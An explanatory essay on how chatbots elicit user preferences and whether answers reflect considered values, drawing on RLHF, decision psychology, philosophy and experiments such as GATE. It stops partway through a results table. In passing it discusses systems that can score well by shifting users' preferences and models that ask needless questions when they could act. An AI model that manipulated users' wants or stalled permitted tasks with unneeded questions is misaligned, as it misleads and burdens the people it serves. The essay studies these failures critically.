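# Eliciting User Preferences by Chatbot: Do the Answers Reflect Considered Values?

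## What it means to ask people for their preferences by chatbot

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking them questions or offering them choices. Researchers, shopkeepers and librarians have long done this. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own, can now ask the questions one at a time, basing each on the last answer, in a conversation called an elicitation dialogue. Another model can then use the answers to predict what the person would choose, or to choose for them. Companies already use these dialogues to tailor products and to help decide how their models should behave. It therefore matters whether the answers express what people would stand by after thinking it over, or whether the questioning partly produced them.

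Suppose a woman sets up a chatbot to pick her news each morning. She types that she wants unbiased, reliable stories, and the chatbot asks her five questions. Should a story mainly alert her to events, or explain them? Does she want foreign news always, or only when it affects her own country? By "unbiased", does she mean no opinion pieces, or opinion from several sides? Is she happy to read about an event while the facts are still uncertain? What does she hope to get from following the news? She answers in a few minutes. The next day the chatbot goes through several thousand stories and shows her twenty.

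The woman is imaginary, but *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that interviews people in much this way and then builds them a feed of posts from the social network Bluesky.

### From question to action

The interviewer model, the program that asks the questions, is often an ordinary language model with written instructions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of the subject and the conversation so far, and told it to ask an informative question that would be easy to answer. Popowski and colleagues gave their interviewer more of a plan. It asks about the purpose of the feed, then its topics, then qualities such as tone, with a list of things to find out at each stage. After every answer, the user marks how much the preference matters, from mild to essential. A separate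 instruction then has the model check whether the conversation has covered the list before moving on.

The system has to keep a record of the user's answers. Li and colleagues pass on the whole transcript, while Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, build up a table of questions and answers. They store each question with its answer because a "yes" is useless without the question, and because doing so helps the interviewer avoid repeating questions.

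Popowski and colleagues go further and have a model rewrite the conversation as a specification. In one of their examples, the user asked for unbiased news in two sentences, and the specification written from the interview fills most of a page. It centres the feed on the United States, sorts posts into bands with scores between 0 and 1, and deducts points for capital letters, excessive emojis and long runs of statistics. The user presumably asked for some of this and a model may have filled in the rest, but the document does not show which is which. Users can correct it, but approving a page of plausible detail is easier than checking it. Anyone auditing the system later will want the transcript as well.

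Next comes the predictor model, which uses the record to guess the person's verdict on things nobody asked about. No question mentioned a port strike or a new malaria vaccine, yet the assistant has to decide whether the woman would want to read about either. Li and colleagues put the whole problem into one expression. Let f be the function that gives the person's real verdict on every item, s the record that the elicitation produces, and g(s) the predictor that works from that record. A good procedure makes

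α · C(s) + β · A(f, g(s))

as small as possible on average across users. C(s) is the cost of producing the record, in words typed for instance. A is the typical gap between the person's verdicts and the predictor's. The weights α and β settle how much of the user's effort a closer match is worth.

This is a sensible way to compare an interview with, say, an hour of labelling articles by hand. But it takes f as given, assuming that the person arrives with a verdict on every story and that being asked only takes up her time. If the questions change f, a small gap at the end could mean that the chatbot found out what she wanted, or that it shifted her wants towards ones that are easy to predict. Li and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

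Finally, a system acts on the predictions. Popowski and colleagues use one instruction to remove irrelevant or unwanted posts and a second to rate the rest. When they combined the two, posts on topics the user had excluded got through because they scored well on everything else. So the feed can be wrong even when the interview and the record are both sound, and a user who sees an unwelcome story can't tell from it which step failed.

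### Where the answers go

The news assistant personalises one system for one person. Google's *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News* announces one commercial version, a feature that lets people describe in their own words what they want more or less of in their feed. This kind of use tolerates errors best, because the person who gave the answers sees the result and can complain.

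Developers also use people's preferences to train general models, for example through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its usual form, people compare pairs of a language model's answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score for how much people would like it. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers with high scores, even if the scores are poor estimates of what people want.

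RLHF is no longer the only method developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes it alongside training on instructions and training on tasks with checkable answers, with RLHF used mainly for matters of style and taste that are hard to quantify.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a limited kind of interview, in which the trainer asks which of two answers is better, then repeats the question for another pair. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), lists what such comparisons leave out, including why the person preferred an answer, how strongly, and whether they were choosing for themselves or for the public good. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, from online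 RLHF, where developers collect more during training. The online version can adapt a little, but the person is still not asked to explain their choices.

A third use is collecting public input on how models should behave. An early example, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), set out a process for gathering principles from the public and training a language model on them. OpenAI has since turned input from more than 1,000 people into guidelines and used them to update its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should act. Chatbots can now interview far more people. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of its model Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries. Researchers set the main questions beforehand, and the model adapted the follow-ups. Anthropic says such interviews help shape how it builds Claude. The people interviewed all had Claude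 accounts and had agreed to talk to it, so they are a specific subset of the public.

These uses call for different questions. The woman with the news assistant might like blunt answers herself but think that a model used by millions of strangers should be gentler. If a chatbot asks her what she likes and a company takes her reply as her view on how models should treat everyone, predicting her replies more accurately won't correct that mistake.

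### What a clarifying question is trying to find out

The chatbot's five questions look alike but serve different purposes. It asks what "unbiased" rules out to find out what the woman meant. In an example from Li and colleagues, someone who says they enjoy tennis articles might follow the professional circuit or want to improve their own serve. That person knows which it is and can easily correct a wrong guess. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) discusses the same gap between instructions and intentions, using the warning of King Midas, whose wish for everything he touched to turn to gold was granted literally.

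The tennis reader may not already know whether they would also enjoy satire about tennis. Similarly, the woman may never have considered whether she likes to read breaking news while the facts are uncertain, but she will still reply when asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the answers used to train AI systems are often constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever is on their minds, or non-attitudes, which come from people with no view on the matter.

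The last of the five questions asks why she wants the news at all. A good answer is very useful for prediction. If she follows the courts because she wants to vote sensibly, the assistant can use that reason to predict what she will want when an election brings up subjects the interview didn't cover. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) makes a similar distinction between preferences, which depend on how a person currently understands the options, and values, which it defines as standards for choosing that do not merely serve some further end.

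Asking people why they want something also gives the chatbot the most room to put words in their mouths. Anthropic reports that many people began by talking about productivity, and that other priorities surfaced once the interviewer asked what their vision would make possible for them. For example, a wish to automate e-mail turned out to be a wish for more time with family. Those people may well have wanted that all along. But most of us, if asked for the deeper hope behind a chore, will come up with one, and family is an easy answer. We can't tell from the transcript whether someone already held the hope or came up with it because the chatbot asked.

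Librarians have long dealt with this problem. Popowski and colleagues take as one of their models the reference interview, in which a librarian treats a reader's first request as provisional, and often misleading, and keeps asking questions until the real need comes out. Later writers describe the librarian and the reader as working out together what the problem is, so that the conversation helps to create the need rather than uncovering one that was there from the start. The difference hardly matters in a library, where the reader can look at the book and return it, but it matters more when an assistant goes on choosing for months without asking again.

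### What people say and what they do

One reason for the assistant to ask the woman what she wants, rather than watch what she reads, is that there is sometimes little to watch. Montazeralghaem and colleagues mention new users, privacy limits on the use of past data, and passing circumstances such as mood and company. Another reason, which applies even when records are plentiful, is that what users say they want can be the opposite of what their behaviour suggests they want. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) call these stated and revealed preferences in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*.

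Behaviour is useful evidence of people's preferences because it is already available, it changes as events do, and, as Gabriel notes, welfare economists have studied it thoroughly. But his objections to relying on it are stronger. Many different sets of aims would explain the same behaviour equally well, and people's choices give information only about situations they have faced. People also choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction. And those who have had little in life may come to want little, so a system that followed their choices would keep giving them little.

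News adds another problem, because clicking takes so little effort. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that a person may click on a link without the click benefiting them or reflecting their values. Kim and colleagues explain that this happens so often on social media because feeds designed for engagement favour emotional and divisive material, which catches fast, automatic attention before people can judge it more slowly. The feed then responds to the click by showing more of the same. Revealed preferences, too, can therefore be partly produced by the system that records them.

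Stated preferences seem to be an imperfect stand-in for what users would choose after careful consideration, although researchers treat them as one, according to Kim and colleagues. People like to look well informed, which can affect their answers. Kim and colleagues guarded against this by having participants design a feed for an invented person instead of for themselves. People can also answer in haste. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the short written answers in their own data as "top of mind" and not deeply reflective, and Popowski and colleagues observe that people may say they want "important news" because those words come to mind most easily.

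The goal is to learn a person's considered values, meaning what they would still endorse as a guide to choice after informed reflection free of steering. Answers and clicks don't reveal these directly. Gabriel makes this point about a related concept, the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, which can be inferred only by correcting the preferences we observe. Somebody has to choose that correction. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes a view that fits both answers and clicks. On this view, people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences carry information about those things but are not the proper target themselves.

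Suppose the woman asked for court reports but then, for a month, opened celebrity divorce stories every time. She may have flattered herself in the interview, or she may have poor self-control at seven in the morning and would be grateful for an assistant that left the celebrities out. Her answers and clicks are consistent with both explanations. Showing her the month's record and asking which feed she wants to keep would help, but that is one more question, and she might answer it differently on another day.

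### Four tasks

Running or judging an elicitation of this kind involves four steps, which are deciding what to look for, asking questions, modelling the answers and testing them. The first step shapes the other three. An interview that aims to predict tomorrow's clicks can ask about habits and stop early, while one that aims at considered values has to give people a chance to reconsider. Asking involves choosing the questions, their wording and their order, and deciding when the person has had enough. Modelling uses a handful of replies to make predictions about cases the interview didn't cover, preferably with an estimate of how uncertain each prediction is.

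A system can pass one test and fail another. The first test is whether the woman gives the same answers next week. The second is whether the predictions match choices that the predictor model has not seen. The third is whether she endorses what the assistant has been doing in her name once she looks at it. A model that predicts her every click on stories about the celebrity divorce does very well on the second test, but she may still want those stories out of her feed.

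## When a stated preference counts as a considered value

A woman who opens every story about a celebrity divorce, but also wants those stories gone from her feed, has two wishes, and her assistant can satisfy only one. Most people would side with her wish to be rid of the stories, but it is harder to say why, since she has both wishes and acts far more often on the wish to read them. Philosophers have worked separately on the endorsement, reflection and information that a considered value requires, and their accounts conflict on whether the preferences of some people an interviewer is likely to meet count as considered values.

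### Endorsing, reflecting and knowing enough

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) answers this by distinguishing first-order from second-order desires. In his definitions, quoted in teaching notes from Pomona College, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as open a story or light a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or to lose, a first-order desire. Frankfurt cared most about cases where someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that craving. When he takes the drug anyway, he gets something he desired, but he acts on a desire he didn't want to act on.

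On this account, the woman's wish about her feed has authority because it is a wish about her other wish. But a desire about a desire is still a desire, and Holton, in *Free Will XII*, presents Gary Watson's objection that valuing something is different from having a second-order desire for it. The woman might want to lose her taste for gossip only because a colleague laughed at it. We would then need to know whether she wants to care about the colleague's laughter, and so on. Frankfurt thought that at some point a person identifies decisively with one side, and that this "resounds" through all the higher levels (quoted in notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, 2019). Greenspan takes wholeheartedness, Frankfurt's later idea, to be what stops the regress, but people can be wholehearted about something they picked up from an advertisement.

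In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a test that does not rank one layer of the mind above another. It starts from considered judgements, which a person makes calmly, knowing the facts and having nothing to gain from the answer. The person looks for principles that would explain these judgements. Where a principle and a judgement clash, the person may revise either, and continues until no further revision is needed. Rawls called this end point reflective equilibrium. He was writing about justice, but the method also applies to a news feed. Suppose the woman's principle is "no gossip", but she wants to read about a minister's affair with a lobbyist. She can give up the story or amend the principle to allow gossip that bears on public office. Either way, she ends up with a rule she has tested against a case. The method has limits, since a set of prejudices can also be consistent.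 It also doesn't guarantee a single end point, which becomes a practical problem when a chatbot decides which case comes up first.

Richard Brandt and Peter Railton both judge desires by the effect of better information. For Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Railton, writing in 1986, asked what a fully informed version of a person would want that person to want in their actual position. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that clear fluids would do him more good. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

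This works well for milk, but David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that it extends to whole ways of living. To compare lives fairly, the informed self would have to know what each is like from the inside, and Sobel pointed out that having some of these experiences rules out having others. Part of an Amish life may be not knowing what the alternatives feel like, and someone who has sampled them all can't have that experience. Rosati added that learning so much would change a person so greatly that it is unclear why I should follow their advice. A chatbot that offers a few facts in five minutes won't create such a person, but it still has to choose the facts and decide how vividly to describe them, and the result of Brandt's test may depend on both.

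In a 1977 essay, Charles Taylor looked instead at the terms in which people weigh their options. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman build on him in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, treating values as a kind of language people use to mark one option as noble and another as mundane. In their example, you are choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend. You want it to be open and to allow an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy has to do with something you cherish. To put this idea into practice, they record a value as a short list of what a person pays attention to when choosing, leaving out whatever is only a means. Two people who both claim to value honesty may therefore value different things, for example if one watches for the limits of her evidence and the other notices whether his words feel true to himself.

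A list like that gives a predictor model much more information than the word "honesty" does. It also allows for a person's values to improve. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another, for a given person and situation, if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The new value may, for example, have clarified what had mattered about the old one all along. This definition uses no outside standard, which will appeal to anyone who doesn't want a chatbot to act as a moral expert. However, someone who had recently joined a cult would also report having outgrown their old values.

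### The case against preferences as a target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al.) argues that AI developers have mostly ignored the gap between what people prefer and what they value. Part of the argument is that a preference ranks one option above another without including the reason. The ranking may reflect a habit of choosing, a liking or an overall judgement, and a model that has only the ranking must guess how it extends to new options.

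Sometimes a person has no ranking to elicit. Suppose she must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom. She may find neither option better and still not regard them as equal. If she did, an extra hundred pounds on one side would decide the matter, but here it would not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap. A utility function cannot represent such a gap because it gives every option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

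One way to keep preferences as the target is to use those a person would have with more information and more thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, and they accept ordinary preference data for narrow jobs such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. Their remaining objection is that people can change without learning that they were wrong. Someone who practises an art form in order to come to love it has not corrected a mistake, so asking what she would want if informed does not settle whether to follow her earlier or later preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have a general assistant follow an ideal of good assistance, which includes leaving hard choices to the person who faces them.

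*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes the point further, objecting that current training methods treat preferences as uniform and static. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), people have preferences at several levels and form some of them while using the system, so a system judged only on satisfying expressed preferences can do well by changing them. These are good criticisms, but an interviewer who looks for values instead of preferences must infer something better from the same answers and choices, which are no more reliable than before.

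### Preference reversals and non-attitudes

The philosophers discussed so far assume that a person already has a preference to endorse, inform or clarify. From the late 1960s, psychologists collected evidence that people often have no ready-made preference.

One of the best-known experiments took place on the floor of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, and Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, gives a typical pair. The safe bet had 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The risky bet had 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. On average the two are worth exactly the same:

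(11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 = (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 = 9 chips.

When people chose between a safe bet and a risky one, they split about evenly. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put the higher price on the risky one, including 87% of those who had chosen the safe one. This is a preference reversal, in which two equivalent ways of asking give opposite orderings.

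Someone who stands by both the prices he puts on two bets and his choice between them can lose money without playing either. Suppose a man would pay up to 12 chips for the risky bet and would sell the safe one for 8, but prefers the safe bet when he has to choose. A trader could sell him the risky bet for 12, let him swap it for the safe one, and buy that back for 8, leaving him with no bet and four fewer chips than he started with. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that this would work on people who persisted in the pattern, as some of them did.

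The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws and designed a study to address them, but the reversals remained. Later researchers eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A chatbot's five questions have none of these features. Even in those markets, people may have learned to be consistent to avoid the penalties, without discovering anything they had wanted before.

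Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found that 90% of preference reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other, came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing, and 10% from circular preferences. Naming a price seems to draw attention to the money a bet could win. When the prizes were instead things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Choosing draws attention to whatever gives the best reason. In another experiment, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% of them reversed. So a chatbot that asks a user "which would you rather have?" may get a different ordering than if it had her score each option separately.

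Slovic argues that people form preferences when asked for them, particularly for choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery. He sides with the third umpire in a joke from Tversky and Thaler, in which the first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing" till he calls them. On the first umpire's view, a preference is like body temperature, which exists whether or not we measure it well.

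The political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, the answers on several issues were only weakly correlated, and some people might as well have answered at random. Many of them apparently had no view and replied out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these non-attitudes, which are no evidence of anything, from constructed preferences, which are partial evidence of what a person gives weight to. People can sound equally confident when expressing either one.

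### Is there anything to discover?

In *Value Elicitation* (1991), subtitled *Is There Anything in There?*, Baruch Fischhoff compares the assumptions that different disciplines make about the values available for researchers to elicit. He warns that researchers can read too much into people's answers, or too little. The sceptic's argument, laid out in steps, is this:

1. An interview discovers a preference only if the person had it before the interview.
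2. If the person had it before, equivalent ways of asking will bring out the same preference.
3. On unfamiliar or value-laden matters, equivalent ways of asking often bring out different ones.
4. So on those matters people often had no preference beforehand.
5. So the interview produces what it reports, and there is no prior fact for it to get right or wrong.

Step 2 is too strong. Two ways of asking can give different answers about a preference that a person really has, just as two bad thermometers can disagree about a real fever. Most reversals come from people overpricing the risky bet. That would fit this picture if we could treat their choices as accurate, but Slovic points out that the label "overpricing" doesn't justify doing so. The casino bets were also worth the same, and a person who is nearly indifferent between two options has little preference that a question could disturb.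 It would be odd to infer from her answers about such bets that she has no settled view on whether to see footage of an execution over breakfast.

Even if we grant step 4, step 5 doesn't follow. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, hold that people cannot know what they want in every situation and have to work out specific preferences from more basic values. Fischhoff (2005) treats this as one step in evaluating anything. If they are right, the woman with the news assistant may have no preference about reports of a port strike but still care about relevant things, such as prices or the people out of work. Her answer will be new, but it can fit well or badly with what she already cared about.

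*Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) describes an experiment that comes close to testing this. People judged how many times more or less serious for society a death from each of 34 causes was than a standard loss. The standard loss was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another, but the multipliers hardly differed. A death caused by alcohol was rated at 0.91 times the standard in one group and 0.89 in the other, and the two groups' averages across all the causes correlated at 0.94. Yet the dollar values implied by these answers differ by a factor of a hundred.

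So people seem to have already had the ranking, while the dollar amounts came from the question. Because these are averages for two different groups, they are better evidence of a shared ranking than of any one person's steady values. Still, they support a limited version of the reply to the sceptic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a mechanism that would fit, in which a person judges the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against one another, then decides. The first stage could be steady while the weighing depends on the setting, so the people who chose the cleaner air and priced the computer higher need not have changed their minds about either.

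An interviewer can therefore trust some kinds of answer more than others. The woman may know very well that she cares more about courts than about football. But if the chatbot asks whether 30% of her feed should be foreign news, she may say yes, and she might also have said yes had it suggested 15%.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that people who design such surveys should work as architects, building a defensible expression of value, rather than as archaeologists. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, designed a chatbot on the related premise that reflection turns latent values into concrete preferences. But designers who help build an expression of value also have a lot of influence over it. In *Knowing What You Want* (1988), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein say that when people don't know what they want, an elicitation method can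 confuse them, hint at the correct answer, or suggest that their opinions are clearer and more coherent than they are. That last danger seems greatest with a chatbot that turns a few hesitant replies into a polished summary.

### Four hard cases

A smoker may tell a health assistant that he wants to quit, then buy a packet the same evening. On Frankfurt's account, his wish to quit counts as a considered value because he wants it to override his craving. On Taylor's account, the craving does not count because he does not see it as a standard to live up to. More information would add little, since he has already read the warnings on the packets. These points all support an assistant that hides cigarette offers from him. But another smoker, a woman of eighty, knows the risks, enjoys smoking and intends to continue. She endorses her desire to smoke. If a chatbot keeps asking about her deeper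 goals until she mentions her health, it replaces her value with a more respectable one.

The second case is a man who has always believed that children should look after their ageing parents at home. He did it for his own mother, he gives the same answer however the question is worded, and he has never heard a serious argument against it. Ghafouri and colleagues list four marks of a genuine preference: stability over time, robustness to wording, success in predicting behaviour, and fit with the person's related attitudes. His preference does very well on these, but Rawls's method would require him to consider some alternatives before it counted as a considered value.

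A considered value is one the man would endorse after reflection, so he can hold one without ever having reflected. He might hear all about the strain on carers, visit an excellent nursing home, and still believe exactly what he did before. Frankfurt (2005) later treated love, like reason, as a source of the constraints people live by, and people rarely come to love their mothers through argument. But his belief may also have adapted to a town with no nursing home that anyone could afford. The interviewer cannot tell whether his belief would survive reflection without asking him about an alternative. Until then, the interviewer can accurately record only that his belief is firm and untested.

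Some people answer with a slogan, such as "Defund the Police", an example Klingefjord and colleagues use. Their chatbot responds by asking about a meaningful choice the person has made and what they paid attention to while making it. The idea is that people find it hard to describe a value they have never used. Someone with a real concern behind the slogan might describe the night she called a neighbour instead of the police when her brother was having a breakdown, and a model can learn far more from that story than from the slogan. But the method suits personal values better than public ones. A person may have thought about capital punishment for thirty years without facing a choice in which it mattered, and would then have no more experience to describe than someone who was only repeating a slogan.

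The last case is the most awkward for interview designers. A retired teacher wants an assistant to give away part of his savings each year, and a chatbot interviews him about the rules it should follow. In one version, the chatbot starts with the food bank where he volunteers and raises distant poverty later. He decides to give mostly nearby, because he thinks obligations grow out of relationships. The figures on malaria trouble him, but he thinks other people are responsible for acting on them first. In another version, the chatbot starts by asking whether a child's death matters less if it happens far away. He says no. When the food bank comes up later, he sees his attachment to it as natural but as a poor reason to let more children die. In both versions he hears the same facts and objections, approves the summary, and still holds the same view a month later.

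None of the accounts immediately settles which answer is his considered value. He is wholehearted each time, and each set of principles fits the judgements he has kept. A fully informed self would also have to learn things in some order. Ruling out both question orders as steering won't help, because questions have to come in some order and neither chatbot was trying to push him. Slovic accepts that quite different justifications could be equally legitimate if people have derived them thoughtfully.

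The idea of a wiser value suggests a possible test. One could show the teacher both outcomes, with the reasoning behind each, and find out whether he would regard moving from one to the other as learning something. If he would move from giving nearby to giving far away, but never back, that is good evidence for giving far away. If he would regard both moves as learning, or neither, he probably has a preferential gap, so there is no answer for better questions to uncover.

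In both versions of the interview, he wants the money to reach people in serious need and would refuse to spend it on a new clubhouse for his golf club, so the record can list those as his values. It should list the split between near and far as undecided, which lets him settle it openly, perhaps by dividing the money equally. A team that runs the interview in only one order won't discover that a user is undecided in this way.

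### Signs to look for

An interviewer can observe only a handful of signs that a preference is a considered value. Some come from the marks Ghafouri and colleagues list, and others from the philosophical accounts. Someone can show any one of these signs without having a considered value.

| Sign | How to check it | Who can pass anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Stable over time | Ask again some weeks later, without showing the earlier answer | Someone who remembers the earlier answer and repeats it |
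| Stable across wordings | Rephrase the question and swap the order of the options | Someone with a slogan, who gives it whatever the wording |
| Informed | Have the person explain the main facts and costs in their own words | The teacher, in both of his interviews |
| Survives counter-considerations | Put the best objection and see how the person deals with it | Someone stubborn who was not listening |
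| Endorsed when read back | Show a summary with some of its consequences and invite corrections | A polite user who approves a fluent page |
| Acted on | Look at choices that cost the person something | An addict, who pays for the drug every day |

A person can just as easily fail a sign for a good reason. The smoker fails the last one most evenings, but his wish to quit may still be his most considered preference. A woman who changes her answer because she has learned something fails the first. Consistent answers can also rest on a misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative, when the people running the study may have meant something else. Her answers are steady and sincere, so repeating the question would not expose the misunderstanding, but asking her what she thinks "helpful" means would.

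Using several signs together helps because they go wrong for different reasons. Someone repeating a slogan can give the same answer however the question is worded, yet be unable to apply it to a case. People may approve a summary out of politeness, but they rarely give up money or a free evening for that reason. How many signs to check depends on what the assistant will do with the answers. For a news feed, it would probably be enough to read the summary back to the user and observe their choices for two weeks. For instructions about medical treatment, an interviewer should check all six signs and hold a second session with the questions in a different order, because the patient may be unable to correct the instructions when someone acts on them.

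## Choosing what the chatbot asks

Each question a chatbot asks gives it some evidence about what a person values, but also uses some of that person's time and patience. Designers have to decide whether a question is worth asking, what form it should take, how the chatbot should follow up the answer, and when it should stop. Researchers have tested each of these decisions, but mostly by measuring how well a system predicts people's quick verdicts or how clear and detailed their answers are, neither of which shows that people would stand by what they said.

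### Asking or acting

Suppose a chatbot is choosing a flat for three friends, and the only preference it is missing is whether one of them would rather have a balcony or a second bathroom. If the same flat is best either way, the chatbot should pick it. If the answer would change which flat is best, it should ask. If no flat fits both the friends' budget and the longest commute they will accept, asking won't help, so it should suggest relaxing one of those limits.

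Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, turn this reasoning into a rule. Let P be what the chatbot knows about the person's preferences. For each complete set of preferences p that fits P, let Γ(p) be the set of actions that would be acceptable. The chatbot then looks for actions that are acceptable whatever the missing preference turns out to be:

R = ⋂ Γ(p), taken over every p consistent with P.

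If R contains anything, the chatbot should act. If R is empty but every p has some acceptable action, it should ask about the preference that determines which actions are acceptable. If the constraints rule out every action, it should propose the smallest permitted change to them.

The researchers gave four models 4,320 invented problems about sharing out objects, scheduling meetings, choosing flats and forming stable pairs, and used exact solvers to work out the right decisions. In half the problems, the model already had enough information and should have acted. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right kind of decision 92.57% of the time, but 303 of its 321 failures were in this half. It failed on about 14% of these problems, compared with less than 1% of the problems that called for asking a question or relaxing a limit. Anthropic's Claude-5-Sonnet failed on about 22% and 4%, respectively.

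Some of this came from the instructions. In another test, the researchers paired problems that looked alike but called for different decisions. GPT-6 Astra got both problems right in 76.67% of pairs under the original instructions, and in 98.33% once the instructions specified what each kind of response had to contain. A designer whose chatbot asks too much should probably try rewriting its prompt first, since that requires no effort from the user.

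No human users took part, and in every problem a solver could list all the possible preferences. Nobody can list them all for the woman with the news assistant, whose wishes might affect thousands of future stories. But the assistant can still apply the idea to one decision at a time. Before asking whether she likes long articles, it can check whether either answer would change tomorrow's twenty stories. If neither would, the question wastes her effort and may prompt her to make up a preference that stays in her record for months.

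People don't agree on when a question is needed either. In *When and How to Ask*, Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026) had a language model search conversations about films and pick out 3,437 turns where a question about preferences might help. Three people then judged each turn. Overall, they accepted about 60% of the model's suggestions, but their agreement on whether to ask was only 0.244, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed better, at 0.531, on what kind of question to ask. A developer who trains a chatbot on the majority's view of when to ask is therefore relying on a fairly weak consensus.

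### Forms of question

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* compares three forms of question that a language model can write. Li and colleagues call this approach generative active task elicitation (GATE).

An open question lets the user reply in any way. In one conversation that Li and colleagues recorded, the model asked which online communities the participant took part in and what drew them there. The participant said they used Reddit and went to very specific forums because they disliked feeds that were too generic. That dislike is useful to anyone building a feed, and a designer might not have thought to ask about it. But open questions take the most typing, and a broad one can be hard to answer.

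A yes-or-no question is easier. One participant, asked whether they liked reading about politics and current events, replied that they tried to avoid politics but sometimes enjoyed political articles. They could qualify their answer only because the interface accepted typed replies. If it had offered just yes and no buttons, either choice would have given the predictor model false information.

The third form is an invented case for the user to judge. In a conversation about when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, the model described someone who steals from a large corporation to feed their family, where the corporation wouldn't notice the loss. The participant said this would probably be fine, but that stealing to get back at the corporation would be a problem. The model had not mentioned revenge. Judging the case led the participant to a condition they might not have written down unprompted.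 They may also have made up the condition on the spot, having never thought about revenge before.

Questions of any form can be about attributes, such as a film's genre, or about particular items. In an example from Xia and colleagues, someone asks for a film and the assistant asks what kinds they usually enjoy, which is an attribute question. They say they want something lighthearted and mention *What We Do in the Shadows*. The assistant then asks whether they would prefer that film or *Jojo Rabbit*, which is an item question. It learns that they like quirky fantasy and the director Taika Waititi, and recommends another of his films. Comparing items can help people who recognise what they like more easily than they can describe it, but the system has to work out which features of the chosen item mattered.

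### The GATE experiment

In their experiment, Li and colleagues limited every participant to five minutes, compared how well the predictor did, and separately asked participants how mentally demanding the process was. They did not directly optimise their formula for balancing the user's effort against the predictor's agreement with the user.

The 388 participants each used one method on one subject, with between 19 and 31 people in each group. GPT-4 served as both interviewer and predictor. After the five minutes, participants gave their own yes-or-no verdicts on a set of test cases, and GPT-4 used the transcript to predict those verdicts. The subjects were:

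- which of 16 newspaper and magazine articles the participant would like to read,
- in which of 28 situations it would be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread,
- which of 54 strings of text looked like well-formed email addresses.

On every subject, one group wrote a paragraph describing their preferences instead of talking to a chatbot. For articles, two more groups labelled real examples, either picked at random or spread across 15 clusters of similar articles.

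For each test case, GPT-4 estimated the probability that the participant would say yes. Its score was the probability it gave to the participant's actual answer, so an estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the participant said yes and 0.2 if they said no. Li and colleagues averaged these scores after each minute of dialogue, subtracted the average before any dialogue, and took the area under the resulting curve. A method that raised the average early therefore did better than one that reached the same average only in the final minute.

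This score has a drawback, because it favours overconfidence. Suppose a participant says yes to 70% of articles of some kind. A predictor that answers 0.7 for all of them scores

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

on average, while one that answers 1 scores 0.7. So a dialogue could raise the score partly by making GPT-4 bolder. Li and colleagues also used a measure that looks only at whether the cases people accepted got higher probabilities than those they rejected. The general pattern held, but the gains were smaller, especially for open questions, and harder to distinguish from chance.

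| Subject | GATE compared with no dialogue | Open questions compared with the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | All three forms of question did significantly better | Better than written paragraphs and both kinds of labelling |
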